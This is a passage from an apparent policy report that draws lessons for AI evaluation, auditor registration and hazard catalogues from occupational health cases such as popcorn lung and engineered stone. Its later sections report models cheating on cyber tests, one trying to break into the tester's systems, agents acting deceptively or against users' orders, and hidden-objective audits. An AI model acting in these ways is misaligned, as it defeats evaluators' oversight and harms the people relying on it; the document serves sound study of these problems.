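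Training may affect health even when the evidence is insufficient to show it. For example, a trial that follows masons for six months cannot detect a disease that takes twenty years to develop. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke and colleagues, 2006), an earlier review of 95 studies, found fewer accidents and illnesses where workers practised a skill instead of just watching a lecture. However, most of those studies did not assign workers to training at random, so employers who chose the better courses may already have had safer workplaces.

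Robson and colleagues recommended that employers continue training but not expect it to have large effects on health. A trained mason can still forget his mask or work for someone who wants the job done quickly, whereas a saw that sprays water reduces the dust even when he is tired. Training therefore works best alongside controls on the hazard, and employers should not use it as a cheap replacement for them.

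Evidence from cyber security is similar. Ho, Mirian, Luo and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of an American hospital system over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. A hospital facing AI-assisted attacks would do better to make stolen passwords useless, for instance by requiring a physical security key, than to rely on staff to spot every false message.

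These studies cover workers rather than specialists. Nobody has shown by experiment how many illnesses the graduates of NIOSH's centres prevent, but workplaces still need people who know how to measure dust and choose the right saw.

### Who trains people to check AI?

Many AI evaluators learned on the job or came through short fellowships. MATS, a research training programme based in Berkeley, pairs fellows with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. Its mentors have included AISI staff. ARENA, a course in London, teaches programmers to build and run evaluations in about a month. Institutes also recruit or borrow academics. In 2023 the taskforce that became AISI brought in Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, as research director.

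AISI's broadest contribution to training may be Inspect, a free software package for evaluations that it released in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of questions or tasks, a method for the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the results. Students can rerun a published test, change one setting and see how the score changes. But they normally practise on models with their safeguards on, and the most sensitive biological questions have to stay private, so they may not learn how to judge the most dangerous results.

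In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, introduced a certificate in AI auditing for people who already hold an auditing qualification. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published the same year, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. The certificate and the standard prepare auditors to check whether a developer has a procedure for approving launches and follows it, but not to find out whether a model can break into a network.

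The EU has set the strongest legal requirements for the expertise of regulators' staff. Its AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, cyber security and fundamental rights, and governments must review those needs every year. UNESCO and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority began a project in 2023 that included training for such authorities. Many other courses for officials don't teach them how to supervise AI companies. The British civil service's 2025 training campaign, for instance, was about using AI at work.

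Incident investigators seem to have the least training available. Cyber security specialists know how to trace a break-in, but an incident involving an AI agent raises further questions, such as what instructions the agent had, which version of the model was running, and whether the same behaviour would occur again. Someone has to preserve the model and its logs before the developer updates them. The American centre's October guidance on agents covers some practices, but no established course or qualification appears to exist.

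### California's register of AI auditors

California has made the first attempt in the United States to regulate who may audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

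The register was originally due by 1 January 2029. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed nine days after the laws, moved the deadline to 1 December 2027 and required the agency to publish its criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still takes effect in 2029.

To register under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), an auditor must provide a list of the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a written procedure that names the standards it uses. It must also explain any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The text requires no examination. It leaves auditing firms to ensure that each team collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills, although the agency may add competence standards later. The state must also tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

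The law is stricter about independence. The client can pay the auditor, but the auditor may not review its own work or have a financial interest that could impair its judgement. It may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on the audit may not seek a job with the client while it is under way. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule.

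Each report must describe what the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access. This would help readers who might otherwise take a clean report as proof that a model is safe, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client, not to publish it. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register.

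The register covers only audits of the internal controls needed to comply with California law, and may not cover laboratory tests of what a model can do. The laws do not require developers to commission an audit, although having one may help in a lawsuit over harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Newsom has asked for advice on whether to place verification organisations inside the largest developers' laboratories.

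The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was writing its own auditing rules before national and international standards had settled, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The law partly allows for this by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". OpenAI supported both bills. Their sponsors argued that developers should not be the only ones to assess their own products. Waiting for settled standards would leave developers as the only assessors for longer.

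Registration at least lets the state know who is doing audits and whom to hold responsible. But AI auditors can register just by describing how they work, without demonstrating their skill as B Readers must do by reading X-rays.

### What to teach when the hazards keep changing

NIOSH could build its examination because silica damages lungs in much the same way from decade to decade. But a syllabus for AI evaluators that listed today's dangerous capabilities would soon be incomplete. A course could instead teach methods of investigation: how to state in advance what result would count as dangerous, tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or is badly set up, read the record of what an agent did, and report uncertainty.

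These methods stay useful longer than a list of hazards, but they are not enough on their own. An evaluator who knows nothing about biology may not notice that a model's answer solves the hardest step in making a pathogen. Listed hazards also give students something concrete to practise on. A sensible course would teach the methods first and use current hazards as examples, with separate modules in biology or cyber security that teachers could replace as models change.

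An examination could test both. B Reader candidates classify images on which experts have already agreed, and examiners could similarly give AI evaluators a model with a known flaw. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Examiners would have to give every candidate the same access, or the test would measure access instead of skill. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

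Candidates should also grade a shared set of model answers, for example by deciding which would give real help to someone planning an attack. The examiners could calculate kappa for these grades, as for X-rays. If qualified evaluators disagreed widely, the scoring rules would need work before anyone used the results to compare models.

Certificates for testing AI should expire sooner than certificates for working with X-rays. In February, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling about every five months. At that pace, models would complete tasks about five times as long after one year and nearly 800 times as long after four. The trend may not last, but a four-year certificate would let practitioners test models very different from any they had used in training.

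Frequent examinations cost money and take evaluators away from their work, and the shrinking number of B Readers suggests that a demanding system can run short of people. Renewal could be narrower than the first examination. French workplace first-aiders, for example, renew their certificates every two years with a one-day refresher. AI evaluators could be tested on basic methods once every few years and take a short practical test each year on current models and tools. Those who failed the annual test could continue to work under supervision, so that an institute would not lose much of its team just before a launch.

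## How hazards that are on no list are detected and classified

Examiners can plant a flaw in an AI model only if somebody has already thought of that kind of flaw. Much of an institute's other work is restricted in the same way, because it starts from a *hazard catalogue*, an agreed list of hazards with definitions, methods of measurement and limits. A new hazard is not in the catalogue, and is usually discovered because a doctor or a tester sees a few cases they cannot explain and has someone to report them to.

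### Why a fixed list misses new hazards

Surveillance systems count cases by code. When a patient dies or claims compensation, a clerk picks the closest match from a list of diseases and causes. If nobody yet knows that a chemical destroys lungs, the list has no entry for the illness it causes. The clerk records the patients under asthma or bronchitis, so the new disease is missing from the official count however many people have it.

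A code can also be too broad. Unless someone also records the material, two silicosis claims look the same even if one worker cut granite and the other cut a new product with three times as much silica.

Tests can also miss hazards they were not designed to find. A chemist who analyses workshop air sets up the instrument for particular substances and may miss others. Someone who tests an AI model writes a scoring rule, such as one point for every password the model finds in a simulated network. If the model takes a password from the scoring software instead, it still gets the point. The tester learns what happened only by reading the record of the run.

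### The popcorn workers

In the 1990s, former workers at a microwave popcorn factory in Jasper, Missouri, developed severe lung disease. Health officials did not at first connect the illnesses with their jobs, according to FoodNavigator's *Flavour production* (2002). A lawyer learned of the cases, followed by Allen Parmet, an occupational physician in Kansas City. In May 2000 Parmet reported eight cases among former workers to the state health department, according to CDC's *Fixed Obstructive Lung Disease in Workers at a Microwave Popcorn Factory*. A later NIOSH document gives the number as nine.

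The suspected illness was *bronchiolitis obliterans*, in which scar tissue permanently narrows the smallest airways. Doctors had mainly seen it in people who breathed a toxic irritant during a large spill. *Bronchiolitis Obliterans Syndrome in Popcorn Plant Workers* (2002) describes four patients who had mixed oil and flavourings and four who had packed the microwave popcorn. They were aged 29 to 53, three had never smoked, and four were waiting for a lung transplant. According to EHS Today's *NIOSH*, about 560 people had worked at the factory since 1992, so roughly one in 70 had a disease that many lung doctors rarely see.

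The state asked NIOSH for help in August, and its investigators examined the current workforce in November. NIOSH found obstructed airways at 3.3 times the national rate. Among workers who had never smoked, the figure was 10.8 times the national rate, which made smoking an unlikely explanation. In 19 of the 21 workers with obstruction, drugs that open the airways did not help, so ordinary asthma was unlikely too.

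The investigators then found more obstruction among workers who had breathed more of the flavouring vapour, which contained diacetyl, a chemical that smells of butter. CDC scientists also found severe damage in the airways of animals that had inhaled high concentrations of the factory's butter flavouring. Science News' *Breath-Taking Popcorn* reported this in 2002, along with further cases at a popcorn factory in Nebraska and at a flavouring manufacturer. The CDC had not yet identified which ingredient was responsible. Later experiments with diacetyl alone produced similar damage, and NIOSH found affected workers at other popcorn plants, including one where it measured as little as 0.02 ppm of diacetyl in the mixing area.

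Diacetyl became a strong suspect about two years after Parmet's report. NIOSH did not publish a recommended limit for it until 2016, and OSHA has never set one.

NIOSH had already investigated the same disease in the mid-1980s, in two young employees of an Indiana company that mixed flavourings for bakeries, but it could not identify the cause. If someone had kept that case open and looked for others like it, the popcorn workers might have had an earlier warning.

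### Engineered stone in Australia

Silica was a known hazard long before engineered stone, a worktop material made from crushed quartz and resin, went on sale, but the new material changed the exposure. According to OHS Career, marble contains about 2% silica and granite typically 30%, while engineered stone can contain up to 97%.

Doctors were the first to notice that engineered stone was making workers ill. An Israeli transplant centre described 25 patients in 2012, and the first reported case in Australia dates from 2015, according to Architecture & Design's *Safe Work Australia's damning report on engineered stone*. Queensland began screening its stonemasons in 2018 and found many who were ill but still working.

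National claims data were less helpful because they covered every kind of work with silica. Insurers accepted 551 silicosis claims in most of Australia between 2010–11 and 2021–22, according to the Office of Impact Analysis, which reviews the government's policy proposals. Analysts had to separate out the engineered-stone workers before they could see that these workers had fallen ill after shorter exposure than other patients, had deteriorated faster and were more likely to die.

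In February 2023 ministers asked Safe Work Australia to study a ban. Safe Work Australia's *Decision Regulation Impact Statement* (2023) describes the agency as a policy body without enforcement powers, whose members represent governments, workers and employers. In August the agency recommended prohibiting all engineered stone, whatever its silica content. Before ministers decided, Bunnings and IKEA announced that they would phase out sales, according to Queensland's industrial relations minister, quoted in Safety Solutions' *Australia to ban engineered stone due to silicosis risk*. Ministers agreed to the ban on 13 December (Safe Work Australia, 2023), and it took effect on 1 July 2024, nine years after the first Australian case.

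The popcorn investigators found the cause by comparing workers with different exposures. In Australia everyone already knew the cause, but officials had to show that one product made the disease so much worse that the usual precautions were not enough. A procedure for new hazards therefore has to detect hazards from familiar substances used in new ways as well as from unknown substances.

### How the European Food Safety Authority screens signals

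The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in food but leaves the rules to others, has such a procedure. EU law has required it to look for emerging risks since 2002. Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues (2026), in *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities*, describe how it dealt with 55 topics in 2025:

1. *Collecting signals.* National food agencies, interested organisations and EFSA's own staff put forward anything that looks odd, such as an unusual outbreak. EFSA gives each signal a unique identifier, so that people can trace it and add information later, according to Food Safety Magazine.
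2. *Screening.* Staff ask whether the hazard is new, whether exposure to a known hazard has risen or taken an unexpected form, and whether some group of people is especially susceptible. In 2025 they took 43 topics forward for closer analysis.
3. *Writing it up.* They judged 25 of these relevant and recorded each in a briefing note.
4. *Expert discussion.* One network of national authorities and another of stakeholders, such as industry and consumer groups, discuss the notes.
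5. *Decision.* The networks conclude that the issue is an emerging risk, that it is not, or that they need more information. They also recommend what to do next.

One of the 2025 signals began with a death in North America from home-fermented corn. Bacteria in the corn had produced bongkrekic acid, a poison that people cannot reliably see or smell in food. Ireland's food safety authority brought the case to the network, which classed it as an emerging risk and recommended public warnings, training for doctors and monitoring in Europe.

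Only four of the 55 topics (7%) were classified as emerging risks. The experts rejected another four and wanted more information on 17. All four emerging risks were known hazards with increased or unexpected exposure, such as engineered stone.

| Year | Signals | Emerging risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 2023 | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| 2024 | 65 | 7 | 11% |
| 2025 | 55 | 4 | 7% |

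Of the earlier figures, those for 2021 come from Food Safety Magazine, those for 2023 from Food Safety News' *EU networks identify seven emerging risks* (2025), and those for 2024 from EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning*. EFSA may have changed what it counts as a signal, since some reports give the number of issues it collected and others the number it discussed. The falling share is therefore weak evidence that the experts have become stricter.

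The procedure is better at sorting signals than at tracking what happens to them afterwards. In its report on 2017, EFSA (2019) said that following up issues it had identified earlier was extremely difficult. It also argued for judging the procedure by how it works rather than by how many issues it finds. That removes an incentive to exaggerate, but a procedure can run smoothly and still miss the hazards that matter. A fairer test would check how many of the past five years' food scares were in EFSA's files beforehand.

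### Three catalogues of AI risks

The largest catalogue of AI risks comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks. The researchers sort each risk by subject, using seven domains and 24 subdomains, and by cause: whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories from 43 frameworks. Even the most thorough of those frameworks missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

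That gap is a good reason not to rely on any single list. But the repository can include only hazards that somebody has already published, so it is more useful for looking up known hazards than for warning of new ones. Its 1,700 entries cover fewer than 1,700 separate hazards, because different frameworks often describe the same hazard in different words. The total has more than doubled since 2024 because the researchers read more frameworks, so the increase is not evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

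The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published by Britain's science department (DSIT, 2026), contains independent experts' summary of existing research. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and broader effects on society, which a minister can absorb more easily than 1,700 entries. Because the report depends on existing research, it lags behind new findings, and a behaviour that testers first see in March may not appear until the next edition.

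The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to an open list. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who must always assess four risks (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

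Developers must also search for risks beyond the four named ones. A developer lists the ways its model could endanger public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must consider incidents, near misses, similar models and any warnings from the AI Office or its scientific panel. It then examines how each risk could arise and spread, and decides whether it is "systemic". If so, the developer must analyse it as thoroughly as the four named risks. Damage to users' mental health, for example, could enter the assessment this way.

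The search has two weaknesses. First, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, so a developer can drop a harm that older models also cause or that affects few people. A similar test might have excluded the case of the eight popcorn workers. Second, the developer searches its own product, and the AI Office may have little to check the result against. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted a foresight unit there, a review of the code about every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. AI changes so fast that emergency updates may be needed fairly often.

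### One behaviour, several names

AISI's research on models that break the rules of a test shows how hard it is to classify a new behaviour. In its cyber evaluations, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network. The model is allowed to hack only certain targets and must follow set rules. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor read the full record of each run to look for violations. Staff adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against violations they had found themselves.

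Every model attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not targets and probed the test software for the answer. In one case, a setup error by AISI had made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. When AISI later asked models about such actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

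AISI defines *cheating* as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, and adds that the word does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. Readers can easily miss that qualification, since cheating normally means deliberate dishonesty. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* said that most of the models "would not admit" to having done anything wrong, but AISI thought some might have misunderstood the rules.

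The American centre, then called CAISI, defines cheating differently, by its effect on the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluators meant to measure and what they built, which makes the result invalid. CAISI's *Background* explains that a model need not break an explicit rule. In one set of tests, models were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server but sometimes just overloaded the server until it crashed. CAISI counts that as cheating. Under AISI's definition, it would be cheating only if the rules or scope of the task excluded it.

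CAISI found that at least 4.8% of runs in that set succeeded through cheating. This figure can't be compared with the 14.1% for GPT-5.4, because AISI counts attempts, including those that failed, and the two institutes used different tasks. It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, but CAISI cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who gave models impossible tasks and found that more capable ones generally cheated more.

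Further labels are possible for the model that tried to get into AISI's systems:

- *By capability*, it is a case of offensive cyber skill, which both the MIT repository and the EU code list.
- *By cause*, it may be *reward hacking*, in which a model has learned during training that shortcuts pay. The MIT researchers put that under AI pursuing its own goals. If the model misunderstood its instructions, the case belongs under lack of robustness instead.
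- *By harm*, it is an attempted break-in, or perhaps a loss of control. If the model had succeeded, it could also have produced a misleading test score, which neither catalogue lists as a harm of its own.

The choice of label influences who deals with the problem. Security staff would restrict the model's access to the internet, the developer would change its training, and the testers would repair the task. All three responses may be sensible, but a single label could lead people to overlook two of them.

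Observers disagreed in the same way about the cyber tests that AISI disclosed in August, in which agents had taken deceptive actions. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with other agents and had left accounts that later agents found and used. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) concluded from the published instructions that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* treated the episode as part of a wider control problem. It acknowledged mistakes in some instructions, but noted that agents had sometimes gone beyond what the instructions allowed even when they could have completed the task as intended.

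### What an open catalogue needs

An AI institute can record an observation before anyone agrees on what to call it. The record would include what the model did and which tools and instructions it had, with separate fields for capability, cause and harm. The cause can be left blank if it is unknown, as it was for the popcorn workers in 2000. A case can also have several labels.

A hazard list needs a category for cases that fit no entry. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the AI reviewers that searched its test records for cheating had a list of known kinds plus an "other" category. The MIT repository has an "other" option for causes but not for its 24 subdomains. A growing number of "other" cases would be a sign that the list needs a new entry.

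Hazards could then move through four stages:

| Status | Reason to place a hazard here | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | One documented case fits no existing entry | Staff look for similar cases and set a review date |
| Under investigation | An independent second case or a successful repeat of the test; one case is enough if the possible harm is catastrophic | Specialists look for a cause and a way to measure it |
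| Listed | Repeatable evidence and a plausible route to serious harm | Testers check for it routinely |
| Retired | Investigators have explained the cases in another way, merged the entry with another, or shown that the harm can no longer occur | The entry stays visible with the reason, and new evidence can reopen it |

An institute should not drop a hazard just because there are no recent cases, since precautions may be preventing them. If silicosis disappeared from a workshop with wet saws, the owner would be unwise to go back to dry ones. People outside the institute should also be able to object before it drops a hazard. EFSA (2026) showed its network a signal it no longer planned to consider and asked for comments on the classification.

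The popcorn cases reached NIOSH through a lawyer, a physician and a state health department, so an AI institute should accept reports from anyone, give each a reference number and tell the sender what it decided. It would have many cases to review. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, documented nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI agents had reportedly acted against their users' orders, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, which repeats The Guardian's reporting. AISI funded the study. Reports rose fivefold over the period, though wider use of agents and closer attention may explain part of the increase.

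Each version of the catalogue needs a number, a date and a list of changes, as the EU code already requires for developers' safety frameworks. If AISI adopted CAISI's definition of cheating next year, its figures could jump without any change in the models. It would have to re-examine old cases under the new definition or publish counts under both definitions for a while. Even the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which announces the repository's fourth version, gives the new total of over 1,700 risks near the top and an older total of 1,600 further down.

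### The problem of false alarms

An institute that investigates every unusual report could have no time for other work. American health departments have investigated hundreds of suspected cancer clusters in residential areas and almost never found a cause, because some neighbourhoods will have many cases by chance alone.

Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose an automatic monitor had searched Anthropic's 141,000 test runs, caught all three cases of unauthorised access and wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000:

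141,000 × 0.001 = 141 false alarms for 3 real cases

A small team could read 144 records in a week or two. If the monitor wrongly flagged one run in 100, the team would have about 1,400 to read. A monitor that flagged fewer runs would reduce the work but might miss one of the three. CAISI had several AI reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and reported cases where the average rating was at least 5, which is a reasonable compromise for measuring how common cheating is. A lower threshold makes more sense when a single missed case could be a break-in at a hospital.

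EFSA's experience suggests that screening keeps the work manageable. It wrote 25 briefing notes in 2025, and a note takes far fewer resources than a full investigation. The popcorn cases would have stood out even in a long queue, because several people with the same very rare disease had done the same few jobs. AI institutes could prioritize cases that are severe, hard to explain by chance and similar to one another.

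A more likely danger is a backlog of cases that nobody ever decides. EFSA's experts wanted more information on 17 of their 25 issues, over four times as many as they accepted. An AI institute should therefore give every open case an owner and a review date, and close it with a published reason if no new evidence has appeared by then. It may also need provisional limits for the most serious suspected hazards, since the popcorn factory's employees were still mixing butter flavouring while NIOSH looked for the cause.

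## How to protect people before a hazard is classified

Institutes and legislators have several ways to protect people while a suspected hazard is still under investigation, and each needs some evidence to start from:

- *Exposure banding* needs a few facts about how toxic a substance is, and gives a rough range of acceptable concentrations.
- *Control banding* needs a rough idea of the danger and of how people use the substance, and gives a type of precaution, such as an extractor fan.
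- An early exposure limit needs animal or human studies and an instrument that can measure the substance in air.
- A *general duty* in law needs proof that the employer or its industry already knew of the hazard.

AI institutes can adopt much of this, but not the units of measurement, because there is no agreed way to measure people's exposure to a model.

### Exposure banding

The US inventory lists more than 85,000 chemicals, but only about 1,000 have an exposure limit from a government or another recognised authority, according to Lentz, Seaton and colleagues (2019) in *The NIOSH Occupational Exposure Banding Process for Chemical Risk Management*. For the rest, NIOSH offers five bands, each a range of average concentrations over an eight-hour shift that should protect workers. The table gives the upper limit of each band, except that band A has none. Each band begins where the next stricter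 one ends.

| Band | Highest concentration of dust (milligrams per cubic metre) | Highest concentration of gas or vapour (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | 10 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 10 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A company can attach its own controls to the bands, such as ordinary precautions for band A and full containment for band E, but the bands themselves do not specify what equipment to buy. Control banding specifies precautions directly. The pharmaceutical industry developed it for new chemicals with little toxicity data, according to *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach*. The British HSE's version gives one of four instructions: ventilate the room, extract the dust at its source, enclose the process, or call an expert.

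NIOSH's process has three tiers, each needing more data and skill than the one below. Benzo(k)fluoranthene, a compound found in soot and coal tar, shows how the tiers work.

Tier 1 uses only the standard hazard codes on a product's safety data sheet. EU law classifies benzo(k)fluoranthene as a presumed human carcinogen, and the hazard code for that classification puts it in band E.

In Tier 2, an occupational hygienist searches approved databases for nine kinds of harm. Each kind gets its own band, plus points if there are any data on it. Cancer, reproductive harm and organ damage from repeated exposure are worth up to 30 points each, respiratory allergy 10, and the others 5. A chemical normally needs 30 of the possible 125 points to get an overall band, so a user cannot band it on skin and eye irritation alone.

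| Kind of harm | Evidence on benzo(k)fluoranthene | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Californian estimates of potency | D | 30 |
| Genetic damage | Positive test in *Salmonella* bacteria | E | 5 |
| Skin irritation | Irritant, severity not stated | C | 5 |
| Eye irritation | Irritant, severity not stated | C | 5 |
| Five other kinds | No data | None | 0 |

The compound's cancer estimate is 1.2 per milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, which falls in band D (0.01 to 10). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies the compound as a probable human carcinogen, which would mean band E, but numerical estimates take precedence over verbal classifications. The total of 45 points is enough to assign a band. The strictest result determines the final band, so the bacterial test puts the compound in band E, at no more than 0.01 milligrams per cubic metre. Without that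 test, it would be in band D, where the limit is ten times higher.

In Tier 3, a toxicologist reads the original studies and could judge whether one bacterial test deserves that much weight.

The process is designed so that a chemical cannot be given a loose limit based on little evidence. Tier 1 never assigns bands A or B, and a single E in Tier 2 overrides the points requirement. But a chemical that nobody has studied has no hazard codes and no points, so it gets no band.

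NIOSH checked the method on chemicals that already had exposure limits. The Tier 1 band matched or was stricter than the limit for 91% of 606 chemicals, and the Tier 2 band did so for 98% of a smaller set. These figures are good evidence that the bands are cautious, but they do little to show whether the bands are stricter than necessary, because a method that put every chemical in band E, the strictest, would have scored almost perfectly. NIOSH ranks bands as the lowest tier of exposure guidance and tells users not to apply them where a proper limit exists.

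### Nanomaterials: advice first, limits later

Engineered nanomaterials have at least one dimension below 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. When companies began making them in quantity, nobody knew how much was safe to breathe. NIOSH published draft advice in 2005 and revised it as it learned more. It recommended enclosures, extraction and filters that already worked for other fine dusts. From 2006 it also sent a field team to companies that invited it, to measure the dust and check the controls, so NIOSH had workplace data before it issued any final limits.

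NIOSH issued its first limits for a nanomaterial in 2011, for titanium dioxide, a white pigment. It recommended 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for fine particles and 0.3 for ultrafine ones. In rodent experiments, lung damage depended on the total surface area of the particles rather than their weight, and a gram of smaller particles has more surface. For the same reason, users of the banding process now move the nanoscale form of a poorly soluble substance to the next stricter band if the only data concern larger particles.

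NIOSH's limit for carbon nanotubes and nanofibres followed in April 2013. It was 1 microgram per cubic metre, a fiftieth of the limit for silica. NIOSH knew of no workers made ill by these materials. It relied on 54 animal studies, of which 44 found lung inflammation and 27 found granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue), according to NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers*. Nanotubes were at least as potent as silica and asbestos in the studies that compared them.

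NIOSH estimated that between 0.5% and 16% of workers exposed to 1 microgram over a working life might develop early, mild lung damage. These were upper estimates, but they meant that 1 microgram was not a safe level. NIOSH set the limit there because its method could not reliably measure less. Occupational Health & Safety (2013) reported that the 2010 draft had proposed 7 micrograms for the same reason. NIOSH lowered the figure when the measurements improved.

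No one could have checked compliance with a limit below what instruments can detect. The drawback of NIOSH's choice is that employers may assume any exposure below the limit is safe, so it was important that NIOSH published the remaining risk alongside it. The limit was also achievable, since NIOSH (2013) reported that some companies already had or planned controls that would meet it.

Regulators have made only some protections against nanomaterials mandatory. In 2013, OSHA advised employers to follow both of NIOSH's nanomaterial limits, but it has not made either into a PEL. Its enforceable limit for titanium dioxide, 15 milligrams per cubic metre of total dust, applies regardless of particle size and is 50 times the limit NIOSH recommends for ultrafine particles. The EPA, which reviews new chemicals before they go on sale, has required respirators and protective clothing for people handling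 certain nanotubes.

### The general duty clause

The general duty clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm, as quoted in the University of Utah's *General Duty Clause*. OSHA can cite an employer under this clause only where no standard covers the hazard, as Fairfax explained in *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause* (2003).

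Employers can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC). OSHRC (2022) lists what the government must prove:

1. Something about the workplace or the work was hazardous.
2. The employer, or the industry it belongs to, recognised the danger.
3. People were dying or suffering serious injury from it, or were likely to.
4. The employer could have reduced the danger by a method that was both practicable and effective.

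The second element makes the clause weak against new hazards. According to National Law Review, OSHA can meet it by showing that the employer knew of the hazard, that the industry generally knew, or that common sense would have been enough to recognise it. Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* notes that diacetyl, the flavouring chemical, now counts as a recognised hazard even though it has no federal standard. In May 2000, before anyone had linked diacetyl to the popcorn workers' illness, OSHA would have struggled to prove that their employer recognised the hazard. The clause also gives employers some reason not to investigate, since testing the air could produce evidence that they knew of a hazard.

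Research can close this gap. Once NIOSH has published a warning and the trade press has repeated it, an employer can hardly claim that its industry had never heard of the hazard, so even a nonbinding recommendation can help OSHA win a case.

The other elements can also be hard to prove. After a March 2023 accident at Americold Logistics, an OSHRC judge found that OSHA had not shown that the company knew, or could reasonably have known, of the dangerous conditions. Some of OSHA's proposed remedies were also too vague for the judge to tell whether they were feasible. The burden of proof is one reason the clause accounts for so few of OSHA's citations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*.

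The clause does have one advantage over ordinary standards, because it can require employers to do more than an outdated standard does. An employer who meets a standard has usually satisfied the general duty too, but not if the employer knows the standard is inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and members of the public whom the work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The prosecution does not have to prove that the industry recognised the hazard, and an employer who claims that nothing more was reasonably practicable must prove it.

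### Provisional thresholds for AI models

Some AI developers have applied strict controls before they had proof of danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the danger threshold in its safety framework, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions follow the logic of NIOSH's Tier 1, in which doubt leads to a stricter band. The difference is that each company wrote its own threshold, judged its own evidence and remained free to change the framework.

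An outside institute could set provisional thresholds that depend on how thoroughly anyone has looked. Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 30 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 300 failures the ceiling is about 1%:

3 ÷ 30 = 0.1, or 10%

3 ÷ 300 = 0.01, or 1%

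A criminal can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Provisional controls should therefore be based on the highest success rate that the tests have not ruled out, just as NIOSH used upper estimates for nanotubes. A developer could earn looser controls by allowing more testing.

| What testers know about a dangerous ability | Provisional controls | What would change them |
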